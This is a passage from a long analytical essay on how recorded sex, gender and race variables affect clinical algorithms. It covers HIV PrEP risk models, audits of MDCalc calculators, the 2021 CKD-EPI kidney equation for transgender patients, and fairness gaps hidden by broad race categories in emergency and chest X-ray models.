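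*Sex Contextualism* (Richardson, 2022) proposes the philosophical version of this advice for laboratory research. Sex contextualism holds that no single measure of sex is correct for every experiment, so researchers should choose one for the question at hand and justify their choice. For instance, cells in a dish have chromosomes but no ovaries or testes, while in a live animal hormone levels may be the relevant measure. The view opposes binary sex essentialism, which treats male and female as two fixed kinds regardless of the experiment.

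Richardson limits the argument to sex, and states that the essay is not about gender roles or gender identity. Carrying it over to health records is a further step, but a fairly natural one:

| Question | What the researcher needs to know |
|---|---|
| Can this patient get cervical cancer? | Whether the patient has a cervix |
| Does a drug interact with oestrogen? | Hormone levels and prescriptions |
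| Do doctors dismiss this patient's pain? | Which gender the doctors perceive |
| Is this patient likely to encounter HIV? | Partners, practices and local infection rates, then anatomy |

In the last row, sex is mostly a stand-in for something else. Watkins, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, discusses the more radical option of dropping the concept of biological sex altogether. Anyone who wants to keep it, including Richardson, then has to show what it can do that more specific concepts can't. That is a fair challenge for HIV prediction, though the M/F field has the practical advantage of being filled in on nearly every record. A developer who drops the field for a better measure that most records lack may end up with a worse model.

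The missing data are the main obstacle to these remedies. Atrius had no record of the gender of patients' sexual partners either, so Krakower and colleagues used rectal tests for sexually transmitted infections as a sign of anal sex, and diagnosis codes such as "trans-sexualism" as a sign that a patient was transgender. The final model included none of the transgender codes. *When algorithms infer gender*, a paper from December 2025, explains that such codes are a poor substitute because they often reflect what insurers reimburse or outdated documentation standards, and they favour patients whose care follows a predictable pattern. A transgender patient who never seeks hormones or surgery may have no such code.

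Albert and Delano ask for the least scrutiny in retrospective research, more when clinicians use a model but can overrule it, and the most when an algorithm's output is final. The Kaiser model belongs in the middle category. *Decision support trial reflects challenges of expanding HIV prevention*, from the Kaiser Permanente Division of Research, describes a 2021 randomised trial of the model with 121 primary care doctors and 5,051 appointments. Doctors who received a message about high-risk patients started PrEP care with 6% of them, compared with 4.5% in the comparison group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Doctors could overrule the alert, but the message left out the risk score and the data behind it, so they could not see whether an M or an F had contributed. They also received no message about patients the model missed.

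### The objection that transgender patients are too few to matter

A developer might reply that transgender patients are too rare to affect a model's results. Take a hypothetical model that catches 80% of infections among most patients recorded as women, but only 40% in a group for whom the F is misleading. For every 1,000 infections among recorded women, the weighted average works out as follows:

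| Group's share of infections | Missed in the group | Missed among the others | Pooled sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 of 10 | 198 of 990 | 79.6% |
| 5% | 30 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 78.0% |
| 30% | 180 of 300 | 140 of 700 | 68.0% |

If the group supplies 1% of infections, the developer is right about the pooled figure. Sensitivity falls by 0.4 points, and a study would need about 38,000 infections to estimate it that precisely, whereas the Kaiser test had 83. But the model misses 60% of the group's infections, three times the rate for other recorded women, whether the group supplies 1% of infections or 30%.

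US figures suggest that the national share is near the low end. Ard, Goldhammer and Irie (2025), in *HIV Prevention for Cisgender Women, Transgender Men, and All People Assigned Female*, give 6,897 diagnoses among cisgender women in 2019 and 46 among transgender men. If all the transgender men were recorded as F, they would make up 0.7% of the total. Transgender women account for more diagnoses. POZ, a magazine about HIV, cites a government count of 2,351 transgender people diagnosed from 2009 to 2014, of whom 84% were transgender women, or about 330 a year. If hospitals recorded all of these women as F, they would make up nearly 5% of diagnoses among recorded women. This estimate combines figures from different years, and the government count probably missed many people.

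The group's share of patients will be much higher at some clinics. A group that makes up 6.5% of a clinic's patients, as at Fenway, and has six times the risk of the others would account for 29% of the clinic's infections. If a developer tests a model on the general population and sells it to such a clinic, the model's sensitivity could fall from nearly 80% to 68% without any change in the model.

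The objection has some force as a point about priorities. At a 1% share, bringing the group up to 80% sensitivity would catch four more of every 1,000 infections, while raising sensitivity by one point for everyone would catch ten more. A health system with money for only one project could reasonably choose the second. But this doesn't excuse leaving the field undefined, since explaining what an F means takes very little effort.

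Small numbers also make the problem hard to measure. If a study has ten infections in the group and the model flags four, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 12% to 74%. Researchers can get more cases by combining data from several health systems, but only if an F in the sex field means the same thing in each system.

### HIV models in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have improved HIV risk prediction for women more than they have clarified what the sex field means. *Development of an electronic health record-based Human Immunodeficiency Virus (HIV) risk prediction*, from July 2025, describes a model for women only, trained on 1,458 women with a new HIV diagnosis and 33,155 without HIV in the south-eastern US. The model identified 83% of cases when it flagged 20% of women, and 42% when it flagged 5%, a large improvement on none out of 14. The researchers added data on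 social conditions, which supplied 11 of the 20 most influential features. This fits Volk's suggestion that women's own medical records leave out much of their risk. The researchers don't explain in the summary how they decided who counted as a woman.

Tassi, Inchboard and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach in *Estimating Unmet Need for PrEP in France*, a conference abstract from November. They trained "sex-specific" models on an insurance claims database that covers 99% of the French population. Separate models let a predictor carry different weight for men and women, a difference that a single model can easily miss. They also make the M/F entry more important, because it determines which model scores the patient. French insurance numbers begin with 1 for men and 2 for women, so the entry in this database is probably legal sex.

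The clearest wording comes from a pilot trial, *An electronic health record-based strategy to increase PrEP decision-making among cisgender women* (2025), which is limited to cisgender women and defines the term, so readers know whom the results are about. A clinic needs to know both a patient's sex assigned at birth and their gender identity to apply the definition correctly. The definition also excludes transgender women, leaving them to other programmes.

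*Utilizing Machine Learning for Predicting PrEP Use Status*, a 2026 study, used phone data instead of the hospital's sex field to predict which of 82 young adults from sexual and gender minorities were already taking PrEP. The data included app use, typing patterns and location. The model worked fairly well, but the sample is tiny, and a health system could hardly collect such intrusive data from all its patients.

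Health records will probably remain the usual source of data for HIV risk models. *Artificial intelligence in HIV research*, a review from July 2026, recommends models trained on structured clinical data for finding PrEP candidates. According to BiotechHunter's copy of a registry entry, *Predictive Analytics and Clinical Decision Support to Improve PrEP Prescribing*, a trial of this approach is under way in 16 US community health centres. Clinicians there will receive alerts about patients whose predicted risk is above a set level, and the trial is due to finish in July 2030. If the centres record gender identity, the researchers could report how many transgender patients the model flags. They could do this well before there are enough infections to calculate the model's sensitivity for those patients.

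## Clinical calculators on MDCalc and two 2026 audits of their sex and gender inputs

A clinical calculator turns a few facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and a blood test result, into a score, a risk or a suggested diagnosis. Most of the formulas come from published studies and are far simpler than a machine learning model. Doctors usually enter the patient's sex themselves by clicking one of two buttons, whereas HIV risk models take it from the health record.

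MDCalc, a website founded by two emergency physicians, has one of the largest collections of these calculators and reports that more than 900,000 US clinicians use it each month. Its co-founder Graham Walker notes that such formulas also increasingly run inside health records and AI tools. Nobody selects the patient's sex there, so the formula uses whatever M or F the record contains.

### Two audits with different totals

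Deb and colleagues screened 821 MDCalc tools in May 2025 and found 84 with a sex or gender input. The heading was "sex" in 69 tools and "gender" in 15. Every tool offered two answers, which were "male" and "female" in 83 tools and "man" and "woman" in one. They counted a tool as conflating sex and gender if its heading and answers didn't match, and 16 tools met that criterion.

They also looked for the paper behind each of the 84 tools and found 76. Four papers didn't specify sex or gender, and two used the words interchangeably. Of the remaining 70, 18 failed the test. Participants' sex or gender came from health records in 55 of these 70 papers and from asking the participants in 13, while the other two didn't give a source.

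The second audit, *The extent of gender/sex variables included in clinical algorithms across medical specialties* (Davis, Danielsen and colleagues, *Health Affairs*, July 2026), reviewed 602 MDCalc tools and found a sex or gender input in 112. Albert, Delano and Richardson are among the coauthors. The audit is concerned with what the variable is meant to measure, which is much the same question as in Richardson's sex contextualism.

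Some of the 112 tools add points for one sex. Others use sex to interpret another input, such as by treating a haemoglobin level of 12.5 as low in a man but normal in a woman. Fewer than half of the tools came with any text justifying the sex input, and developers had updated only five since release. An old formula may still be good, but if its developers never explained why they included sex, later researchers can't easily check whether the reason still holds.

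| | Deb and colleagues | Davis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tools reviewed | 821 | 602 |
| Tools with a sex or gender input | 84 (10.2%) | 112 (18.6%) |
| Main question | Does the heading match the answers? | How does the tool use the input, and why? |
| Main result | 16 tools fail | Fewer than half give a reason |

Oddly, the smaller review found more tools with such an input. Growth of the site can't explain this, because if all 602 tools were among the 821, Deb and colleagues should have found at least 112 with an input. The totals may differ because the teams visited the site at different times, and a third review, *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development*, covered 690 tools.

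The teams probably counted different things. A tool that uses sex only to interpret another value may have no sex button, only a question such as whether haemoglobin is "below 13 in men or below 12 in women". Davis and colleagues would probably count that tool, and Deb and colleagues might not. Confirming this would require comparing the two lists tool by tool, because the published figures aren't enough.

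### Is "gender: male/female" an error?

Nearly all the tools offer "male" and "female" as answers, so whether a tool passes Deb and colleagues' test depends almost entirely on its heading. All 15 tools headed "gender" failed, while 68 of the 69 headed "sex" passed. MDCalc could eliminate all 16 failures by changing 15 headings and one pair of answers, without changing any patient's score.

The test can also fail a good question, because many people use "male" and "female" for gender. The National Academies panel on sex and gender included both words among the answers to its recommended question about current gender.

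The tools that pass are a bigger worry, because a tool with the heading "sex" and the answers male and female passes even if its developers took the values from a column as unclear as MIMIC's. Since 55 of the 70 source papers relied on health records, tools with this hidden problem could easily outnumber the 16 that failed.

Deb and colleagues' two lists of failures also show that a calculator's wording can change while the data behind it stay the same. Nine tools fail both on MDCalc and in their source papers. Another nine fail only in the papers, because MDCalc's versions have headings that match their answers. Those nine formulas still rest on the same patient data, so MDCalc has corrected the wording without making the variable any clearer.

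Deb and colleagues reply that defining these inputs is "not a semantic exercise". They blame how developers specify the variable, because a doctor who can't tell which fact the formula needs may enter something different from what the developers measured. This is a good point, since a transgender woman's doctor might well click "female" under the heading "gender" and "male" under "sex", and get two different scores from one formula. But it is also a reason to want a better test than comparing headings with answers. Deb and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine whether any mismatch changed a score or a patient's care.

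### A stroke score with a point for female sex

The main example of possible harm is CHA2DS2-VASc, a score for the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Doctors use it to decide who should take blood thinners. Patients get points for age, heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, vascular disease and earlier strokes, and women get one more point. The label for this last item is "gender" in the paper that introduced the score and "sex" on MDCalc.

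Deb and colleagues warn that a wrong entry could affect the decision to prescribe. This can happen when the score and the treatment threshold are based on different entries. European guidelines from 2020 recommended treatment from two points for men and from three for women, so the extra point for women and their higher threshold cancelled out if both steps used the same entry. Suppose a transgender man has one risk factor worth one point, and software that reads an F in his record adds another. If his doctor then applies the men's threshold, he qualifies for a blood thinner that the guideline would not have recommended had both steps used M or both used F.

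In 2024 the European Society of Cardiology dropped the sex point from CHA2DS2-VASc, a stroke risk score. Deb and colleagues explain that being female mainly modifies the effect of other risk factors and doesn't independently cause stroke. *Investigating real world consequences of biases in commonly used clinical calculators* found that CHA2DS2-VASc performed worse for men than for women. It also cautions that calculators can affect groups very differently even without sex or race as inputs.

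### The 2021 kidney equation

The standard equation for kidney function has no separate threshold to offset the sex entry. MDCalc hosts this equation too, and it is on neither of Deb and colleagues' lists of failures. The Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published the current version in 2021. The equation estimates the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of fluid the kidneys filter per minute, from the level of creatinine in the blood.

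Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove. A high level can mean that the kidneys are working poorly or that the patient has a lot of muscle. As *Approach to Interpreting Common Laboratory Pathology Tests in Transgender Individuals* explains, the formula assumes that men have more muscle, so the same creatinine level gives a man a higher estimate. In full, the equation is

eGFR = 142 × min(*Scr*/κ, 1)^α × max(*Scr*/κ, 1)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age × *s*,

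where eGFR is the estimated rate in mL/min per 1.73 m² of body surface, and *Scr* is creatinine in mg/dL. Three of the values depend on sex:

| | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| α | −0.241 | −0.302 |
| *s* | 1.012 | 1 |

When creatinine is above κ, the "min" term equals 1 and only the "max" term matters. Below κ it is the other way round. For two 50-year-olds with a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL, the calculation is:

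- **Man:** 142 × (1.2/0.9)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^50 = 142 × 0.708 × 0.733 ≈ 74
- **Woman:** 142 × (1.2/0.7)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^50 × 1.012 = 142 × 0.524 × 0.733 × 1.012 ≈ 55

An estimate that stays below 60 for at least three months counts as chronic kidney disease. The woman could therefore be diagnosed from the same blood results that would reassure the man. At age 50, the choice of M or F determines whether the estimate is above or below 60 for any creatinine level between about 1.12 and 1.42.

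When creatinine is above 0.9, a patient entered as F gets an estimate 25% lower than the same patient entered as M. Nearly all of the difference comes from κ. The 1.012 factor, which someone skimming the formula might take for the whole sex adjustment, raises a woman's estimate by about 1%.

### The right entry for a patient on hormones

*Transgender Person and Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis for HIV* describes a transgender man being considered for PrEP whose kidney function estimate was 52 with the female setting and 69 with the male one. Two older formulas also put him below 60 as female and above it as male. Doctors don't usually prescribe the most common PrEP pill to people whose kidney clearance is below 60, so the choice of setting could determine whether he was offered it.

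Patients may not know which setting their laboratory used. The American Kidney Fund's *Gender versus sex and kidneys* notes that it isn't always clear whether the estimate was based on sex or gender. Researchers also don't agree on which is better, and *A Holistic Framework for the Evaluation of Kidney Function* concludes that the answer is unknown.

The evidence is strongest for people taking testosterone, which builds muscle. A meta-analysis, *Effects of gender affirming hormone therapy with testosterone on renal function*, pooled results from 407 people after a year of treatment. Their average estimated kidney function fell by 17 points with the female setting and by less than one point with the male setting. The researchers think the early fall probably reflects extra creatinine rather than kidney damage.

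A steady estimate under the male setting isn't necessarily accurate, because the male formula barely responds to changes in creatinine below 0.9. Researchers have to measure GFR directly to find out whether kidney function changed. In *Unveiling mechanisms underlying kidney function changes during sex hormone therapy*, Van Eeghen, Pyle and colleagues (2025) did this by infusing iohexol and tracking how fast the kidneys cleared it in 44 transgender people, before hormone therapy and again after three months.

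In the 21 people on testosterone, fat-free mass, which includes muscle, rose by 9.7%, while measured GFR showed no statistically significant change. In the 23 on feminising therapy, fat-free mass stayed about the same and measured GFR rose by 3.6%. Some of the fall in creatinine on oestrogen may therefore come from a real change in kidney function. None of the participants had kidney disease, and three months is a short time for muscle to change.

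*Understanding the Role of Sex Hormones in Cardiovascular Kidney Metabolic Syndrome* reports that after a year creatinine rises by about 0.15 in transgender men and falls by about 0.09 in transgender women. The table combines these changes with the findings above by applying the 2021 equation to two invented 30-year-olds. It assumes that their GFR estimates were correct before treatment and that the three-month changes in measured GFR still hold after a year.

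| Patient | Creatinine before and after | GFR before | GFR after, if the assumptions hold | Estimate after, entered as F | Estimate after, entered as M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender man | 0.75, 0.90 | 110 | 107 to 110 | 88 | 118 |
| Transgender woman | 0.95, 0.86 | 110 | 114 | 93 | 119 |

The male setting comes closer for both patients. For the transgender man, this agrees with *Managing kidney disease in the trans community*, which recommends using gender identity for trans men after six months of hormones. The same paper finds the research less clear for trans women and non-binary people. One possible reason, shown in the second row, is that a transgender woman may still have a creatinine level closer to a typical man's after a year on oestrogen. The female setting might suit her better later if she loses more muscle, so always using gender identity, or always using sex assigned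 at birth, would probably be wrong for some patients.

A doctor can run the equation with both the male and female settings. If both results fall on the same side of the threshold for the decision, the setting doesn't matter. If they fall on opposite sides, a different test may help. Collister, Saad and colleagues (2021), in *Response to "Assessment of Renal Function in Transgender Patients With Kidney Disease"*, recommend measuring GFR when a decision requires an accurate figure. They add that measuring it isn't feasible at every visit, and that 24-hour urine collections, one of the usual methods, are often inaccurate.

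Another option is cystatin C, a blood protein whose level depends much less on muscle. But hormones seem to affect it too. *Embracing sex-specific differences in engineered kidney models* cites a study in which changes in cystatin C raised the estimate by 7 points on feminising therapy and lowered it by 6 on masculinising therapy. The formula in that study had no sex setting, so choosing M or F can't have caused these shifts. It is unclear how much of them reflects a real change in the kidneys.

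### Why the race term went and the sex term stayed

The 2009 version of the equation also multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. For a 50-year-old woman with a creatinine of 1.2, it gave 61 if she was Black and 52 if she wasn't. The race entry could therefore raise her result above the threshold for kidney disease. The 2021 equation gives 55 in both cases.

CKD-EPI had included race because Black participants in earlier studies had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured GFR. By 2020 many kidney specialists thought this was a poor reason to treat race as a biological input. A task force of two US kidney organisations spent ten months on the question and, according to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, considered 26 approaches. One concern was how to apply a Black or non-Black setting to multiracial patients. Another was that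 higher GFR estimates for Black patients contributed to delays in seeing specialists and joining transplant waiting lists, as Mass General Brigham's *National Policy Associated With Increased Kidney Transplants for Black Patients* notes.

The task force recommended that all US laboratories adopt the new equation immediately, as *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports. Greater accuracy was not the reason. CKD-EPI compared several versions with measured GFR in 4,050 people, of whom 579 were Black, and found these median errors:

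| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race term | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
| 2021, without race but with cystatin C added | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high |

Refitting the equation spread the error across both groups, but the difference between the groups grew from 3.2 to 7.6 points. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* cites another study, by Hsu and colleagues, in which leaving race out of creatinine equations also made them less accurate. Supporters of the change can reply that roughly 87% of the new estimates in both groups were within 30% of the measured value, which is accurate enough for many decisions.

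They can also point to transplants, where the US transplant network required hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the old equation had disadvantaged. More than 21,000 people were credited with extra waiting time, just over a year and a half on average. The American Kidney Fund reports that the policy was associated with about five more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black patients.

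All the versions that CKD-EPI tested kept age and sex. *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI* gives the usual justification, which is that sex and age are biological variables and race is a sociopolitical construct. This justification is incomplete because the relevant trait is muscle mass, which recorded sex indicates only indirectly. Recorded sex can therefore mislead doctors about a frail man or a female weightlifter as well as about transgender patients.

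The better argument for keeping sex is that removing it would cause larger errors. Entering M instead of F raises the estimate by about 34%, twice the effect of the old race term. If the equation gave both 50-year-olds in the earlier example the midpoint of their results, about 64, the estimate would be roughly nine points too low for a typical man and nine too high for a typical woman, who would no longer meet the threshold for kidney disease.

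The University of Maryland School of Medicine (2025) describes a framework for checking whether sex is "prognostically necessary", meaning that a tool would be less accurate without it, and whether keeping sex would penalise a group that bias has already disadvantaged. Sex is necessary for accuracy in the creatinine equation, but it might not be with a different blood test. *Cystatin C Based Equation to Estimate GFR* presents a European formula that uses the same scaling factor for cystatin C whatever the patient's race or sex. The formula was more accurate than commonly used equations in groups from Europe, the United States and Africa. The cystatin C test costs more than the creatinine test, and fewer laboratories offer it.

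Davis and colleagues want a systematic review of which sex and gender inputs are still warranted. MDCalc is already part of a similar effort on race, a $2.6 million project called ENGAGE that will select influential calculators for redesign. ENGAGE's published aims don't mention sex or gender.

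## Emergency and chest X-ray models and what broad race categories hide

Unlike the 2009 kidney equation, most emergency and chest X-ray models don't use race as an input. Researchers use race only afterwards, to check whether a model works equally well for everyone, and they usually compare four or five broad groups. A model can pass that check and still miss many Korean or Brazilian patients, because a broad group's error rate is an average across smaller groups whose rates may differ widely.

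Movva and colleagues were the first to measure what broad race categories hide in clinical risk scores. They used MIMIC's emergency records, where the race column contains both "Asian" and more specific entries such as "Asian - Chinese".

### The emergency department experiment

The data cover about 418,000 visits by 201,000 adults to the Boston hospital that supplies MIMIC's data. Movva and colleagues sorted patients into four broad groups and 26 detailed ones. Four of the 26 detailed groups consist of people who gave only a broad group.

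| Broad group | Patients | Named detailed groups | Visits with no detailed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 126,000 | Russian, Brazilian, Portuguese, Eastern European, other European | 92% |
| Black | 32,000 | African, Cape Verdean, Caribbean | 83% |
| Hispanic | 14,000 | Puerto Rican, Dominican, Guatemalan, Mexican, Salvadoran, Colombian, Honduran, Cuban, Central American, South American | 9% |
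| Asian | 11,000 | Chinese, Indian, Southeast Asian, Korean | 39% |

The detailed labels are also a mixture. They include both "Colombian" and "South American", and "African" covers a continent. Movva and colleagues call all of them race for convenience, but note that some are countries of origin or ethnicities.

They tested predictions of three outcomes:

- admission to hospital, which followed about 45% of visits
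- a critical outcome, meaning death in hospital or a move to intensive care within 12 hours (about 6%)
- a return to the emergency department within 72 hours of going home (about 3%)

Two of the five risk scores, NEWS and CART, are simple formulas that doctors already use to spot patients who are getting worse. The other three are logistic regressions, one for each outcome, which Movva and colleagues trained on 64 variables such as age, sex, vital signs, past illnesses and the triage nurse's rating of urgency. The variables did not include race. A more complex type of model gave nearly the same pattern across groups.

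They measured each score's false positive rate, false negative rate, AUC and AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged patients who turn out to have the outcome, and AUPRC summarises precision across all levels of sensitivity. Unlike AUC, AUPRC depends on how common the outcome is. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the outcome's frequency, which is about 0.45 for admissions and 0.03 for return visits.

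For the trained models, Movva and colleagues split the patients at random 1,000 times, training on 30% and testing on the other 70%. They then compared each detailed group with its broad group, using a stricter significance threshold to allow for 312 comparisons. With three outcomes and four broad groups, each measure has 12 combinations in which a detailed group could stand out:

| Measure | Combinations with at least one detailed group that differed significantly |
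|---|---|
| False positive rate | 12 of 12 |
| False negative rate | 8 of 12 |
| AUPRC | 8 of 12 |
| AUC | 6 of 12 |

For example, the admission model had a lower AUPRC for Colombian and Mexican patients than for Hispanic patients as a whole, and a higher one for Salvadoran patients. Reporting only the overall result for Hispanic patients would have hidden these differences.

### Variation within and between broad groups

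Movva and colleagues then asked whether the hidden differences were large compared with those that fairness studies normally report. For each outcome and measure, they calculated two standard deviations (SD), which express how far the groups' values typically lie from their average:

between = SD(White, Black, Hispanic, Asian)

within = ¼ × [SD(detailed White groups) + SD(detailed Black groups) + SD(detailed Hispanic groups) + SD(detailed Asian groups)]

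With three outcomes and four measures, there were 12 pairs of outcome and measure. Variation within the broad groups was larger than variation between them in 9 of these pairs, and in some it was more than twice as large. In several pairs, the five Asian groups alone differed more from one another than the four broad groups did.

This comparison gives every detailed group equal weight, so the 250 Cuban patients count as much as the 4,169 Puerto Rican patients. One small group with an unusual error rate can therefore raise the "within" figure considerably. Equal weighting is reasonable if the aim is to treat groups equally, but a high "within" figure doesn't mean that most patients' results were far from their broad group's average.

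### Brazilian patients coded as White

Movva and colleagues found little evidence that the differences arose because the models saw too few patients from small groups. For admissions and critical outcomes, a group's size had no significant relationship with any of the four measures.

The groups differed in how often the outcomes occurred. MIMIC lists its 820 Brazilian patients under White, and they make up 0.7% of that group. All three trained models had a significantly lower AUPRC for Brazilian patients than for White patients overall. Brazilian patients were also admitted to hospital less often. Movva and colleagues conclude that the model underestimated their risk and therefore missed more of those who needed admission and raised fewer false alarms.

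A lower admission rate can produce that pattern even when every predicted risk is correct. Suppose a model gives each patient a risk of either 70% or 30% and flags those at 70%. With invented numbers for 1,000 patients in each group:

| | All White patients | Brazilian patients |
|---|---|---|
| Given a 70% risk and flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Given a 30% risk and not flagged | 500 | 800 |
| Admitted | 350 + 150 = 500 | 140 + 240 = 380 |
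| False negative rate | 150 ÷ 500 = 30% | 240 ÷ 380 = 63% |
| False positive rate | 150 ÷ 500 = 30% | 60 ÷ 620 = 10% |

The predictions are perfectly calibrated in both groups, yet the model misses twice as large a share of the Brazilian patients who need a bed. Raising Brazilian patients' scores would reduce the misses but make their predicted risks too high. So a gap in false negative rates doesn't by itself show that a model misestimates a group's risk. Some of the real models did misestimate risk for some groups, though. In 8 of the 12 combinations of outcome and broad group, at least one detailed group had a significantly different calibration error from its broad group.

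The low AUPRC for Brazilian patients is also partly due to the measure itself, because even random guessing gets a lower AUPRC when the outcome is rarer. Across the 26 groups, AUPRC and both error rates were correlated with how often the outcome occurred, but AUC was not, so outcome rates can't explain all the differences between groups.

How a subgroup is coded affects how visible its results are in the reported averages. Movva and colleagues followed US census guidance in counting Brazilians as White and not Hispanic, a choice that some researchers contest. If they had counted these 820 patients as Hispanic, the patients would have made up nearly 6% of that group. Their results would have had roughly nine times as much weight in the Hispanic average as they had in the White one, with no change in the model or in anyone's care.

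Patients' medical histories also differed. Compared with other Asian patients, Indian patients were about three times as likely to have hypothyroidism, and Chinese patients were 2.5 times as likely to have a particular diagnosis of chronic hepatitis B. Black patients who named a more specific group had fewer long-term illnesses than those who didn't. Movva and colleagues suggest that many of those who did were immigrants, who tend to be healthier than Black Americans born in the US.

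Finally, the same symptom could carry a different risk in different groups. To test this, Movva and colleagues fitted two regressions within each broad group:

1. outcome ~ features + detailed group
2. outcome ~ features + detailed group + features × detailed group

The first model lets each detailed group's risk be higher or lower by a fixed amount. The second also lets predictors, such as a fast heartbeat, count for more in one group than in another. For admissions and critical outcomes, the second model fitted significantly better in all four broad groups. Within three of the four, even the link between the triage nurse's urgency rating and critical outcomes varied between detailed groups. A rating of 3 may therefore mean something different for two patients who are both recorded as Asian, possibly because nurses judge urgency better in some groups than in others.

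Adding a fixed correction to a model for each detailed group wouldn't change that group's AUC or AUPRC. Movva and colleagues don't take a position on whether race should be an input.

### Whether small groups create the differences

Chance creates larger performance gaps between small groups than between large ones, so the detailed groups could appear to vary more than the broad ones even if the model worked equally well for all of them.

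To account for this, Movva and colleagues cut the broad groups to about 15% of their size, so that the average broad group had as many patients as the average detailed group, and repeated the comparison. The estimates for the broad groups became less certain, but the variation within broad groups was still larger than the variation between them in the same nine pairs.

The check is helpful but weaker than it seems, because the 117,403 White patients with no detailed group raise the average group size. The average detailed group has about 7,000 patients, but the median has about 900. Fourteen of the 26 detailed groups have fewer than 1,000 patients, while the smallest reduced broad group, Asian, would still have about 1,700. Chance therefore probably still adds more to the "within" figure than to the "between" figure, so 9 out of 12 may be somewhat too high.

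The tests of individual groups are better protected, since a small group has to differ by more to count as significant. But for the trained models, Movva and colleagues estimated uncertainty by reshuffling the same patients. Two test sets that each contain 70% of the patients must share many of them, so results vary less between reshuffles than they would between fresh samples. For NEWS and CART, they used the bootstrap, which draws new datasets from the original with replacement and doesn't have this problem. Some detailed groups were still outliers in false positive rate in 11 of 12 combinations for NEWS and in all 12 for CART.

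Repeated data from the same patient can also make chance gaps between groups look significant. Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the race labels among patients in a set of chest radiographs so that no real gap between groups remained, then tested for gaps in the false positive rate. At the usual 5% level, 52% of the tests were significant when they treated every image as independent, but only 5% were when they resampled whole patients with all their images. The bootstrap for NEWS and CART drew "datapoints", which may mean single visits. The problem should be milder there, because emergency patients averaged about two visits each, compared with four images per patient in the radiographs from the same hospital.

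These checks make it very likely that broad groups hide real differences in performance. It is less clear whether the hidden differences are larger than the visible ones.

### Patients who gave no detailed group

All the patients came from one emergency department, and Movva and colleagues warn against applying their results for a particular group to the same group elsewhere. Brazilians in Boston may differ from Brazilians in Florida in age, income and reasons for coming to hospital.

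The missing detail is probably the bigger limitation. Most visits by White and Black patients have only the broad label, so variation within the two largest groups is mostly invisible. Movva and colleagues list three possible reasons: the patient had no narrower identity, the form didn't offer theirs, or the patient didn't know they could give one. The second reason is plausible for many Black patients, because someone whose family has lived in the US for generations would be unlikely to choose any of the narrower options, which are African, Cape Verdean and Caribbean.

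Data from New York State also suggest that the options on hospital forms matter more than patients' reluctance to answer. Since 2014 the state has encouraged hospitals to collect detailed groups for Asian, Hispanic, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, and more than 70% of hospitals do so. Between 2016 and 2022, hospital records included a detailed group for 42% of responses from Asian patients, 40% from Hispanic patients and 58% from Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. The figure was 0.1% or less for White and Black patients, but almost no hospital collected detailed groups for them. The one hospital that collected detailed groups for American Indian and Alaska Native patients got them in 96% of responses.

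These figures don't show how many patients declined to answer, because the records don't show which patients the staff asked. Even at hospitals that collected detail for Asian patients, more than half of the responses lacked it. But millions of patients answered, which suggests that hospitals can get this information. The US government's new combined question collects detail from every group by default.

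### Missed diagnoses on chest X-rays

The best-known fairness result for chest X-ray models is based on broad patient groups. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examines models that can label an X-ray "no finding", meaning that it looks healthy. Underdiagnosis happens when a model gives that label to a patient who has a disease. These missed diagnoses are false positives for "no finding", so the underdiagnosis rate is that label's false positive rate.

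In MIMIC's chest X-rays, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for Black and Hispanic patients than for other race groups. It was also higher for female patients, patients under 20 and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. These missed diagnoses could be especially harmful if a hospital used the model to decide whose X-ray a radiologist reads first.

Two years later, *Coarse Race and Ethnicity Labels Mask Granular Underdiagnosis Disparities in Deep Learning* (2023), by Preetham Bachina and colleagues, found that broad labels concealed differences in missed diagnoses between detailed groups. Bachina also coauthored a 2025 review of fairness testing in radiology, which the Radiological Society of North America summarises in *Radiologists Share Tips to Prevent AI Bias* (2025). A chart in the review shows underdiagnosis rates for detailed groups such as Korean and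 Indian. Rates differ within every broad group, often by more than they differ between broad groups.

Movva and colleagues found the same pattern in a different kind of model. The 2021 result may therefore be true but incomplete. A high average for Hispanic patients could come from similar rates in every detailed group or from very high rates in one or two of them, and a hospital would respond differently in each case.

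Few researchers can check this, because most public X-ray collections lack the data. RSNA cites an earlier count by Paul Yi, the review's lead author, which found that only 17% of 23 chest radiograph datasets reported race or ethnicity. Even when race is available, rare diseases provide few cases to divide among groups. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026), an audit of missed rare findings, used 78,946 test images from MIMIC, which had 2,889 positive labels across 13 rare findings. Korean patients made up about 0.25% of the emergency patients. If they had the same share of these labels, they would account for about seven.

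Dividing patients by age within each sex can also reveal hidden gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a model trained on X-rays and their written reports. The model's underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20 percentage points.

### One threshold for every group

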